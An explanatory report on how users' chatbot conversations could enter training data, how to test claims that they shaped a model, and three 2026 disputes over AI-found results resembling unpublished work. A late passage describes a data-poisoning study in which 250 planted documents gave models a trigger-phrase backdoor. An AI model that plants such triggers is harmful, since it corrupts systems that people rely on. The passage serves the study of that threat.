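# Verifying whether a user's conversations shaped a deployed AI model

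## How conversations can reach a model, and what a claim of influence asserts

If a mathematician describes an unpublished proof to a chatbot, and the same company's next model produces a similar proof, how could anyone establish whether the conversations helped shape that model?

Companies that run chatbots use some of their customers' conversations to build new chatbots. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini each run on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The company sets the weights by training the model. According to Anthropic, training starts with pre-training, in which the model processes huge amounts of text, split into short chunks called tokens, until it can predict the likely next word. In post-training, people judge alternative answers to the same prompt, and the company adjusts the model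 towards the answers they prefer. The training set is all the text and feedback used to set the weights at any stage.

A released model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so a conversation can affect them only later, when the company trains an update or a successor. A user who claims this has happened (the claimant) usually receives a denial and has no way to check it, as in three disputes in 2026.

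### From the chat window to the training set

A conversation is first stored as a record attached to an account, and how long the company keeps that record limits what it can do with it. Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user picks another period (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, October 2026). Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it and then removes it within 30 days, with some exceptions (*Europe privacy policy*, 24 August 2026).

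The company then checks the account's consent setting and filters the conversations that pass. OpenAI (2025) described a tool, Privacy Filter, that finds names, phone numbers and email addresses in training data and masks them while keeping the surrounding text. Such a filter protects people's identities, but even if it worked perfectly, it would leave an idea such as a new lemma in the data.

Next, the conversations are de-identified. OpenAI separates ChatGPT conversations from user accounts before using them to improve models, and Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID, according to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. This helps protect privacy but makes it harder for a claimant to trace their conversations. Once OpenAI has de-identified a chat, a deletion request no longer covers it, and OpenAI promises not to re-identify it unless the law requires it. A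 company that has kept this promise can't find one person's training records by looking up a name, so it would have to search by content.

A company also does not have to use every conversation it is permitted to use, so permission does not show that a particular conversation went into training. Google, for example, sends only a subset of chats to human reviewers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025), a Stanford comparison of six developers, found no details in the companies' policies on whether they train on all chats from users who have not opted out.

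The remaining chat data can enter a model by several routes. The most direct is further pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the words of a chat just as it would with a web page. In fine-tuning, the company trains the model on examples of good answers, and these examples can be based on real chats. Google's reviewers, for instance, read chats and suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve later answers.

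Ratings influence a chatbot less directly. A company can use many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to build a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like, and then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. The claimant's rating only slightly changes how the reward model scores answers, and their idea need not appear anywhere in the text the chatbot trains on.

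Conversations can also train safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen for dangerous or forbidden content. A classifier may block a chatbot's answer, but training the classifier does not in itself change the chatbot's weights. A company could therefore truthfully report that a conversation trained "a model" but not the model in dispute.

Synthetic data is the hardest route to trace. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it increasingly uses its own models to generate training text for future ones. If an earlier model had learned something from a conversation, the text it generated could pass that on to a later model that was never trained on the conversation. This is an inference from OpenAI's practice, and the company does not report that it has happened with users' ideas. Anthropic also lists internally generated data among its sources, and it may reuse the same training material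 at several stages and for newer models, so a dispute over this year's model can depend on a chat from years ago.

Inclusion means that the claimant's conversations, or data derived from them, were in the training set. Derived data includes de-identified text, summaries, ratings, reward models and synthetic examples that a company makes from conversations. A denial that covers only the original transcripts therefore does not rule out inclusion.

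Shared chats could also reach a model through the public web, whatever their authors had chosen in the consent setting. OpenAI at one time let search engines index chats that users had shared by link, but dropped the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also posted shared chats for indexing. Anyone gathering public web text for training could have picked up such chats.

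A chatbot with memory stores details from a user's earlier chats and adds the relevant ones to the model's input along with the new question. Retrieval does the same with documents or web pages. Both change the answer without changing the model's weights, so neither is training. OpenAI puts the controls in separate menus, with training under "Data controls" and memory under "Personalization". A temporary chat can draw on existing memories, although OpenAI does not train on that chat. If the chatbot describes the proof while the claimant is logged in to their own account, that is therefore almost no evidence of training. The same answer given to a stranger, with memory and web search off, would be better evidence, though the model might still have learned the idea from someone else's published work.

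### What the companies allow themselves to do

AI companies normally train on conversations from personal accounts. OpenAI may train on what users type and upload unless they opt out. Google trains on chats when the "Keep activity" setting is on. In March 2025, Google stated that this setting, then named Gemini Apps Activity, was on by default for adults.

Until it changed its terms in 2025, Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had opted in, apart from feedback and material flagged for safety. It announced the new terms on 28 August, gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training, and began asking new users at sign-up. Anthropic presents this as a choice to allow training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), a record made for the monitoring project Open Terms Archive, classes it as a move from opt-in to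 opt-out. ConductAtlas, another tracker of such terms, reproduces a clause from Anthropic's privacy policy that permits training "unless you opt out". In a dispute, the label matters less than the claimant's account setting on the date of each chat. Anthropic applied the new terms to "new or resumed" chats, so a claimant who resumed an old chat may have made it eligible for training.

Opting out mainly affects future training. OpenAI and Google stop using new conversations after a user opts out. Anthropic also excludes earlier chats from future training, but leaves them in training runs already in progress and in finished models. None of these settings removes a conversation from a model already in use. Deletion has similar limits. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even after the user deletes their activity, because it has already disconnected the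 chat from the account.

A user who has opted out of training can still make a conversation available for it by rating an answer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, one thumbs up or thumbs down allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years after such a rating and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Google collects the feedback along with the last 24 hours of chats, including any files in them. Few people who rate an answer to report a mistake are probably thinking about this, and a claimant may well have forgotten rating one.

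Safety review is the other large exception. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for review to improve its detection of misuse, including by training models for its Safeguards team. The clause in ConductAtlas's copy also covers using flagged chats to "advance AI safety research". Google still uses chats for protection and security when Keep activity is off, with help from human reviewers. It also tells users that their Gemini settings do not control whether it processes chats into anonymised data to improve its services. In the same notice, Google promises not to use chats to improve its AI models if the setting is off and the user sends no feedback. It is unclear how these two statements fit together, and the answer would matter a good deal to a claimant whose setting was off.

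OpenAI and Google exclude temporary chats from ordinary model training, and Anthropic excludes incognito chats. If a user saves a temporary chat at OpenAI, it becomes a regular chat and the account's usual settings apply.

Business customers get different terms. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, or from its API, which lets other software call its models, though an organisation can choose to share data. Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to Claude for Work, its government and education products, or its API. Google may handle work and school accounts under separate terms. Many academics have both a university account and a personal one, so checking which one the claimant used could settle the matter before anyone tests a model.

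The Stanford comparison by King and colleagues found that six developers appear to train on users' chats by default: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The team read 28 of the developers' documents as they stood in May 2025, and updated the Anthropic entry for its later change. They coded the documents by hand, and a second team member reviewed each person's work. The evidence is thinner for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention the practice. The finding there rests on a notice inside Amazon's chatbot, and the paper's table marks Amazon "Not Specified". Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data from chats before training.

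King and colleagues studied company policies, which describe what companies allow themselves to do. When a company wrote that it "may" train on chats, they assumed it did unless it disclaimed the practice. That assumption is reasonable for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but it is weak support for the claim that the company trained on any particular user's twelve conversations.

### Four different claims

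People who argue over such cases often slide between four claims:

- Staff, or a running model, read the chats.
- The chats, or data derived from them, were in the training set (inclusion).
- The model would behave differently had the company left them out (counterfactual influence).
- They caused one particular output.

A running model must process every chat to answer it, so the only question open to dispute is whether staff read chats too. OpenAI lets authorised personnel and contractors see user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support or fix faults, handle legal matters, and improve models unless the user has opted out. It logs all such access. Anthropic states that by default none of its personnel can read retained conversations, and that human review requires a controlled process, for example after an automated flag.

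The mathematician's case shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose training is off and the mathematician asks for help with a fault in the app. A support employee opens the chat and reads the proof, but nothing goes into any training set. Suppose instead that training was on, and the training set included both the chats and a colleague's lecture notes with the same argument. If a model trained without the chats would have handled the problem equally well, the chats were included but had little or no influence. Or suppose the chats did make the model better at problems of this type, but the disputed proof came from a session in which another user had pasted in the key step. The model would have finished that proof even without the chats, so they influenced the model but did not cause the output.

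If conversations caused an output through the model's weights, then they influenced the model, and they or something derived from them were in the training set. This can happen without any employee reading the conversations, because software can do all the selecting and training. An employee who did read them could remember an idea from them and use it in a new project. That might be a serious grievance, and a search of the training set could miss it completely.

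A claim of counterfactual influence compares the model trained on the full training set with the model that the same procedure would have produced without the claimant's conversations and everything derived from them. The two would almost certainly differ, since nearly every training example changes the weights a little. Training also involves chance, so even two runs on identical data can give slightly different models. The claim worth arguing about is that removing this material would change the model's behaviour on some stated kind of question by more than two runs on the same data differ from each other. King and colleagues call it "practically impossible" to isolate the impact of any particular piece of training data, but they assert this in passing and do not test it.

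Whether conversations caused a particular output is also a matter of probability, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose the model produces the disputed idea in 10 of every 1,000 answers to a certain prompt, and would have produced it in 1 of every 1,000 without the conversations. Then, on average, at least nine of those ten answers would not have contained the idea without the conversations. Nobody could tell which ones, so a claimant with one of the ten answers would have a strong case but could not be certain that the conversations caused the idea to appear in it.

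### Error rates, burden of proof and who can see what

Any test for inclusion will sometimes miss data the company used and sometimes flag data it did not use. The true positive rate is how often the test flags data the company used, and the false positive rate is how often it flags data the company did not use. How far a claimant can trust a positive result depends on both rates and on how many claims are true to begin with.

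Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, and 1,000 users claim that a company trained a model on their chats. If the company trained on the chats of 100 of them, the test flags 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so a positive result is right 57% of the time. If the company trained on the chats of only 10, the test flags 6 of them and about 50 of the rest, so a positive result is right about one time in nine. The test also misses 40 of the 100 users in the first case, so a company could not use a negative result to prove that it hadn't trained on a user's chats.

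The burden of proof determines who must convince the judge or regulator, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In an American civil suit, the person suing normally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A result that is right 57% of the time would just meet that standard, provided the court accepted the assumption that one claim in ten is true, which the company's lawyers would dispute. Data protection law can shift the burden to the company. Where a person has a legal right to object to the use of their data, Anthropic accepts that it must stop using the data unless it can demonstrate compelling legitimate grounds or needs the data for legal claims.

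How much anyone can prove depends on what they can see, and users see the least, only their own chats, their current settings and the model's answers. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* of 18 May 2026, ChatGPT users can export their history, which establishes what they typed and when. Users can also ask a company what data it holds on them, but Anthropic warns that rights over training data are limited and the process is complex. The reply also comes from the company they are trying to check.

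The company has the stored chats, the training set, the weights, and any records it keeps of past settings and staff access. It can test the model's internal probabilities, which an outsider may be unable to do, and it could in principle retrain a model without the disputed data. But de-identification may have removed the link between a person and a training record, unless the company kept provenance logs, which record where each piece of training data came from and what happened to it.

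A court's expert sees what the judge orders the company to produce, but a confidentiality order often prevents the expert from telling the claimant everything. What a regulator sees depends on its statutory powers. It can also investigate whether the company honours its opt-outs across all its users, which no single claimant can do.

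## Resemblance and timing: three disputes of 2026

In each of these disputes, an AI company's discovery resembled unpublished work that users had shared with the company's AI tools. The users could not see the training set, so they argued from the similarity between the two pieces of work and the timing of events.

### Thom, Kun and the non-sofic group

Andreas Thom of TU Dresden studies groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table with arbitrarily small error. For decades nobody knew whether every group is sofic. Thom and Gábor Kun had published one approach to the question using expanders, which are sparse networks in which every set of up to half the points has many links to the rest.

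In the months before August 2026, Thom and a Dresden colleague discussed extensions of that approach with ChatGPT. Thom switched off model training on 29 June, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). Anything he wrote before that date may have stayed eligible for training.

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results that an internal version of its next model, Astra, had found. One was a construction of a non-sofic group. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model produced the mathematical arguments and that people working with it prepared the manuscripts.

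The construction followed the expander route, which surprised Thom because most specialists had expected more from methods based on quantum games. OpenAI's command of the techniques "made me wonder how the model found this route", Thom wrote in a post quoted in The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*.

Soon after the announcement, Thom emailed two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck, to ask whether the conversations had been "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". His question covered both inclusion in training and access by the running model. Sellke answered, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

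Taken literally, the answer denies both. But Sellke did not explain how he knew, and nobody can be sure about training without checking the account's settings, the dates or the data. It is also unclear whether "that" covers derived data. Thom published the exchange in September and called the answer dishonest. He argued that it could only have addressed direct access, although his email had also asked about training.

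Thom wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial, including the datasets and model versions involved and the settings on the account. He does not claim to have proof that the company used the chats. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI had not publicly addressed the posts by 10 September. Sellke may have had a good reason for certainty. For example, if the data for that version of Astra had been collected before the conversations, giving the collection date would have answered the question about training.

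The result also has a good explanation that doesn't involve the chats. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, and Thom co-authored the 2019 paper. A model trained on public mathematics could have learned from both. Thom summarised the result on MathOverflow and called it "creative and at the same time elementary", which doesn't sound like someone recognising an argument he had already typed into ChatGPT. If the chats did contribute, they probably supplied an idea used in the proof rather than the finished proof.

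The choice of an unfashionable route is also weaker evidence than it seems, because outsiders see only the route that worked. If the expander route was the easiest, a system that tried several would have ended up there however the specialists ranked them. However, OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, which does not suggest a very long search, though it is unclear whether that figure includes failed attempts.

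Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, complained about another of the ten results, OpenAI's proof about packing spheres. He said it presented an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written as its own. His complaint concerns a published paper, not private chats, so a model can evidently come very close to a specialist's work through the literature alone. OpenAI later revised its announcement, which had said that the ten problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. The revision dealt with credit for published work and did not address Thom's question.

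### Buckmaster, Alpöge and the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without viscosity. In the "forced" version of either problem, an outside force acts on the fluid.

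Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on such problems for almost a year. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they made heavy use of Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. Their main result was that a smooth force can produce a singularity in the Euler equations.

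OpenAI then announced the same kind of singularity for the full Navier–Stokes equations, which resolved the prize problem. It used about 10,000 agents, which were copies of an unreleased model that worked in parallel and exchanged messages. The dates below come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Willison's account and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

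| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge make their breakthrough |
| 22 August | They have a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training the new model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two prize problems have fallen, and sets the model to work on the open ones |
| 5 September | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
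| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean check and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

Both teams relied on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in public over several years. Quanta Magazine describes it as a way of building a singular solution from an infinite cascade of well-behaved layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force could be rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Both teams appear to have got past this obstacle within weeks of each other. The published programme explains why their methods look related, but it cannot by itself explain how each team got past the obstacle.

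Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI's staff replied that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer, according to the statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

OpenAI wrote publicly on 8 September that its researchers and agents had not seen any of the pair's work before publication, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, although it thought this unlikely.

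This denies only one of the four claims, the one about access. The company left inclusion open, and therefore counterfactual influence too. The denial covers only access to user data "in order to solve this problem", and people at OpenAI also read chats for other reasons. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models. The report does not connect those readers to Buckmaster's drafts, but such work could bring a chat into the training data without anyone on the mathematics team seeing it.

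Bubeck made a narrower denial to the press the same day: "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." This rules out one way the drafts could have reached the running agents, but it doesn't address what the model had already learned in training. According to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran without live web access.

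OpenAI also argued that the proofs "differ significantly". The argument is stronger for the Euler equations, where OpenAI's agents had solved the unforced problem and the pair had solved the forced one. For Navier–Stokes, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that the company's proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Both descriptions could be fair, since two proofs can share a strategy and differ on almost every page. Both teams released formal proofs, so they can be compared, but a careful comparison would also need the pair's drafts, including ideas they had abandoned. Even if the proofs differed completely, that would be evidence only against copying, because a model could learn a technique from someone's chats and use it in a different proof.

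On the evening of 9 September the company went further. It told *The New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have "influenced the system in any way, including training". This statement addresses both inclusion in training and influence on the system. It also covers the most important period, because the breakthrough came in mid-August. It does not cover Alpöge's prompts, any chats in other OpenAI products, or anything from roughly the first nine months of the project.

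The statements of 8 and 9 September are compatible. If the company stopped collecting training data for this model before early July, it could confidently rule out the recent prompts and still be unsure about older ones. An account setting could also explain its confidence. The quoted sentence gives no reason. A cut-off date would help both sides, because the company could easily publish it and an auditor could check it against the company's records.

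Thom took the caveat of 8 September as a sign that Sellke's earlier answer had been too broad. The two statements concern different models, so they do not contradict each other. OpenAI was still training the Navier–Stokes model in September, whereas Astra had produced the non-sofic group by 1 August, and the company may have trained them on different data. Still, the caveat makes Thom's request for an explanation more reasonable, because OpenAI could not say in September whether data derived from two named users had reached its models, yet it had given Thom an unqualified assurance a month earlier.

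The parties also argued over authorship. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name removed. Bubeck denies trying to take credit from Alpöge for the pair's own work, and apologised for a remark about Buckmaster's career. This dispute may affect how much the two sides trust each other, but it is not evidence about what was in the training set. TNW listed the facts that would help: which products and plans the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain.

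### Mestre and the enzyme system

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had studied one enzyme system for four years. His team often used Claude in this work and gave it important findings, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026).

On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system with features resembling those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind much of modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the work as done "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that about 950 agents had searched a large DNA database, and that nobody yet knew what the system did. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic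 says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents picked out 3,500 candidate systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them to 20.

Hunt (2026) reported on 8 October, in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work. This is a closer match than in either mathematical case, since Mestre says the finding itself is the same and not just the method. In September he had said he suspected that the discovery had benefited from his team's work. By October he was not alleging deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

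Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. The *New York Times* reported the reply in an article that *The Irish Times* ran as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

The first half of the reply denies that transcripts were included, but leaves open whether derived data was. The denial needs explaining because Anthropic's consumer terms have since 2025 permitted training on the chats of users who allow it. The terms don't require such training, so the denial may be true of every Claude model. It may instead apply only to the version that the agents ran on, or only to the Copenhagen team's own transcripts, which Anthropic's ordinary terms would exclude if the team used a university or business account. Each reading would need different evidence to verify.

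The second half denies access for only one group of employees. That denial matters more than it might at another company, because Anthropic describes a single team "working on everything from training Claude in biology" to running laboratory experiments. The people who might want a rival's unpublished finding are therefore among those who help train the model. This isn't evidence that they took anything. Anthropic could rule out the most direct route by showing from its access logs that they could not open user chats.

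The known dates don't show whether Claude could have been trained on the Copenhagen team's relevant findings. Anthropic formed the research group in the spring of 2026 and announced the result that September, and Mestre's project goes back about four years. The answer depends on when the team gave Claude those findings and when Anthropic last added data to the version that made the discovery.

If the system in dispute was among the 20 finalists, the match may not be a striking coincidence. The agents were looking for something unusual, and presumably so was Mestre. A system with conspicuous CRISPR-like repeats might attract the attention of anyone who searched the same data. Any given candidate would have had a 0.6% chance of selection only if the agents had picked 20 of the 3,500 at random.

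### Other explanations for a match

Published literature is the leading alternative explanation for the resemblance in Thom's case and a partial one in Buckmaster's. In Mestre's case, the shared source might be the DNA database itself. Enzyme systems exist in nature whether or not anyone has written about them, so two groups can find the same one independently.

Independent rediscovery is more plausible when the system can clearly produce results of similar difficulty. Nearly 100 OpenAI agents solved the unforced Euler problem, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not announced, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. A system that could solve the Euler problem would not have needed someone else's finished proof, and the pair had no finished proof of the full Navier–Stokes result to leak. But if chats with specialists had made the model better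 at fluid equations in general, they would have helped with the Euler result too, so that result does not establish where the ability came from.

Human direction can produce a resemblance even if nothing from the claimant influenced the model's weights. OpenAI says its staff moved agents to the most promising problem, used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group, and passed them to other groups. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the proof took "very little human input", a description Buckmaster disputes. Bubeck also said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. On that account, people steered the effort without supplying the mathematics. Mestre's October suspicion also concerns human direction. A scientist who had heard a conference talk or read a related paper could direct the agents to the right family of enzymes, and the search would still look largely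 automatic.

A rumour can help in a simpler way, by leading a company to think a problem is worth attacking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that rumours about Anthropic's models prompted the effort. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026). The rumour was wrong, since the pair had solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes, but it still helped start a search that cost millions of dollars.

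Buckmaster alleges that the rumour included more than that. Scientific American reported that he believes OpenAI turned to forcing only after hearing about the pair's work. Forcing was an often-ignored part of the problem, so a tip about it would have been valuable. OpenAI replies that it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, and the two versions that ask for a singularity allow a smooth outside force. The official text alone could therefore have led some agents to forcing. Time-stamped prompts and staff messages from those days would show whether anyone mentioned forcing before the agents found it. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts.

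More than one explanation can be true. A rumour might have prompted the choice of problem, the method might have come from the literature, and old chats might have made the model slightly better at using that method. The table lists the evidence that would count for and against each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Published literature | Earlier papers contain every distinctive step the two works share | A shared step appears in the chats and in no earlier publication |
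| Independent rediscovery | Models that could not have learned from the chats often reach the same result from the same prompts | Such models almost never reach it, even after many attempts |
| Human direction | Prompts or staff messages name the method or the target | Complete prompts contain only the problem statement |
| Rumour | Staff discussed the rumour, and then chose the problem or the method | The company was already using that method on that problem |
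| Training on chats | Records place the chats or derived data in the training set, and the model does worse without them | Data collection ended before the relevant chats, or complete records show that the company excluded them |

Outsiders can do some of this work themselves by searching the literature and by giving the original prompts to a model from a company whose products the claimant never used. In Buckmaster's case that excludes both Anthropic and OpenAI, since the pair used both companies' tools. If the other model finds the same route, the resemblance loses most of its value as evidence. A failure is harder to interpret, because the other model may just be weaker.

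### How much a resemblance can prove

A match is evidence of training only to the extent that it is more likely with training than without it. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before anyone compares the two works, that a claimant's chats influenced the model on the problem in question. Suppose also that the model would take a certain route 80% of the time with that influence and, because the route is in the literature, 40% of the time without it. If the model takes that route, the chance that the chats influenced it rises from 10% to only about 18%.

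Now suppose the match is an odd intermediate step that appears in no publication. The model would reproduce it 30% of the time with the chats' influence and 0.3% of the time without it. The same calculation gives about 92%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rare detail is stronger evidence than a general likeness, even though the model would be less likely to reproduce it. The argument is weak in practice because the result depends on how often the model would have produced the detail without the chats, and nobody in the three disputes has published an estimate of that.

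Coincidences also become more likely as the number of users and announcements grows. Suppose that for each of OpenAI's ten August results there was a 30% chance that some specialist had discussed similar unpublished ideas with ChatGPT. There would then be a 97% chance that at least one specialist found an announcement familiar, even if OpenAI trained on none of their chats. Specialists who notice a match come forward, and the others have no reason to. The existence of a claimant is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI trained on specialists' chats, though any particular claimant may still be right.

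Dates can rule out training on a chat more easily than they can prove it. A chat that took place after the company last added training data cannot have changed the model's weights, however closely the model's output resembles it. An earlier chat could have changed them, but so could every other eligible chat from those months.

To make the best case from resemblance, a claimant should therefore start with the chats rather than the company's announcement. They could export the dated history, list the steps that appear in no publication, and remove any they had told colleagues about or presented in a talk. Arbitrary choices, such as an unusual constant or a harmless mistake, are especially useful because someone solving the problem independently would have no reason to repeat them. The similarities reported in the public accounts of the three disputes are a route, a method and a finding, none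 of which is an arbitrary choice of this kind.

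## Experiments on how far one user's data can change a model

A match between a chat and a model's output matters only if the chat could have changed the model, and one person's share of the training set is tiny. Suppose a mathematician's chats over a year total 400,000 tokens and the company trains on 15 trillion, the figure Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) give for the Llama 3 models in *Hubble*. The chats would supply about one token in 38 million. Their effect isn't necessarily that small, though, and researchers can measure such effects by adding known text to a training set and comparing the resulting model with one trained without it.

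### What one exposure leaves behind

Measuring the effect of one text requires two training runs that differ only in that text, so researchers usually estimate the effect with formulas instead. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, ran such a comparison at a small scale. They trained 32 models of 124 million weights each. For 24 of them, they replaced one text in one early batch, the 256 texts used for a single update to the weights. The replacement was a short passage about a real person, a passage about an invented person, or random characters. Fifty updates later, models trained on a passage gave each of its tokens about 4% more probability than models that had not been trained on it.

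By the end of training, more than 9,000 updates later, the team could no longer detect the difference. The final weights still differed from those of an otherwise identical model trained without the inserted text. The distance between them was almost half what it would have been if the two models had started from different random numbers. But it was about the same whatever the inserted text was, even random characters, so an investigator could not use this comparison to determine what the model had learned.

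A lasting effect could still exist but be too small for such an experiment to find. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) looked for one in OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about a billion weights. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of its training and swapped in 7,814 documents, nearly all of them real papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts. They had paired each document with another of similar type, length and difficulty, and chose at random which of the two to include. They used the institute's own release as the comparison model.

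In 4,832 of these pairs, both documents were new to the model, which was then trained on one of them once. That single exposure raised the probability of each token by 2.2% on average, compared with the document left out of training. Speck and Shepard would probably have missed an effect of that size, so the two results are compatible.

A 2% rise in the probability of a paper's exact words falls far short of showing that the model can use its theorem. The more interesting result for claimants is that the papers Banaei and colleagues left out gained about 4% per token, nearly twice what inclusion itself added. This is probably because research papers made up 90% of the inserted text, so the model got better at papers in general, although differences between the computers may have contributed.

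If chats behave in the same way, a thousand specialists' conversations could together make a model much better at fluid equations, even though removing any one specialist's chats would change very little. A company could then truthfully tell each specialist that the model would have done about as well without their chats.

### Repetition and dilution

The effect grows with the number of copies. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the growth was almost proportional, and 32 copies of a paper roughly doubled the probability of its average token. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a test of knowledge rather than wording, using 2,048 invented facts about things such as a made-up bicycle company. Models not trained on the facts answered questions about them at chance. Accuracy rose quickly with the first exposures and more slowly after that.

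The best evidence that a tiny share of the training data can be enough to change a model comes from research on sabotage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

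Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The mathematician in the example above typed and read about as much, so a heavy user can easily supply enough text. But all 250 documents taught the same simple lesson, whereas a year of research chats covers many topics and includes many failed attempts.

Wei and colleagues, unlike Souly and colleagues, found that models trained on more text remembered less from the same number of copies. They inserted passages, biographies, test questions and dialogues between 1 and 256 times into the training data of models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights, which they trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The results may differ because Souly and colleagues' trigger phrase was so unusual that ordinary text did little to overwrite the models' response to it. Another possible reason is that Souly and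 colleagues mostly used larger training sets for larger models, which Wei and colleagues found need fewer copies. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of text for models of the same size and saw little change.

Of these materials, Wei and colleagues' dialogues are the most like chats, though the speakers were playing assigned characters. A model given a username and ten possible characters did little better than chance at picking the right character. In the reverse test, the best model picked the right username from ten 34% of the time, for dialogues it had been trained on 64 times.

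### When the text arrives, and what comes after

Updates early in a training stage usually change the weights more than later ones do, but there is also more training left to overwrite the change. Banaei and colleagues observed both effects. Documents from the first sixth of the stage produced a jump about four times as large as documents near the end did, but at most 21% of it remained, compared with up to 82% for the late documents. By the end, early and late documents had left traces of roughly equal size.

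This balance depends on how a company schedules its training. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of a full pre-training run, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted the same texts only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they spread the copies evenly. Models also seem to retain familiar material longer. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion weights showed less forgetting of examples it could already predict easily before fine-tuning.

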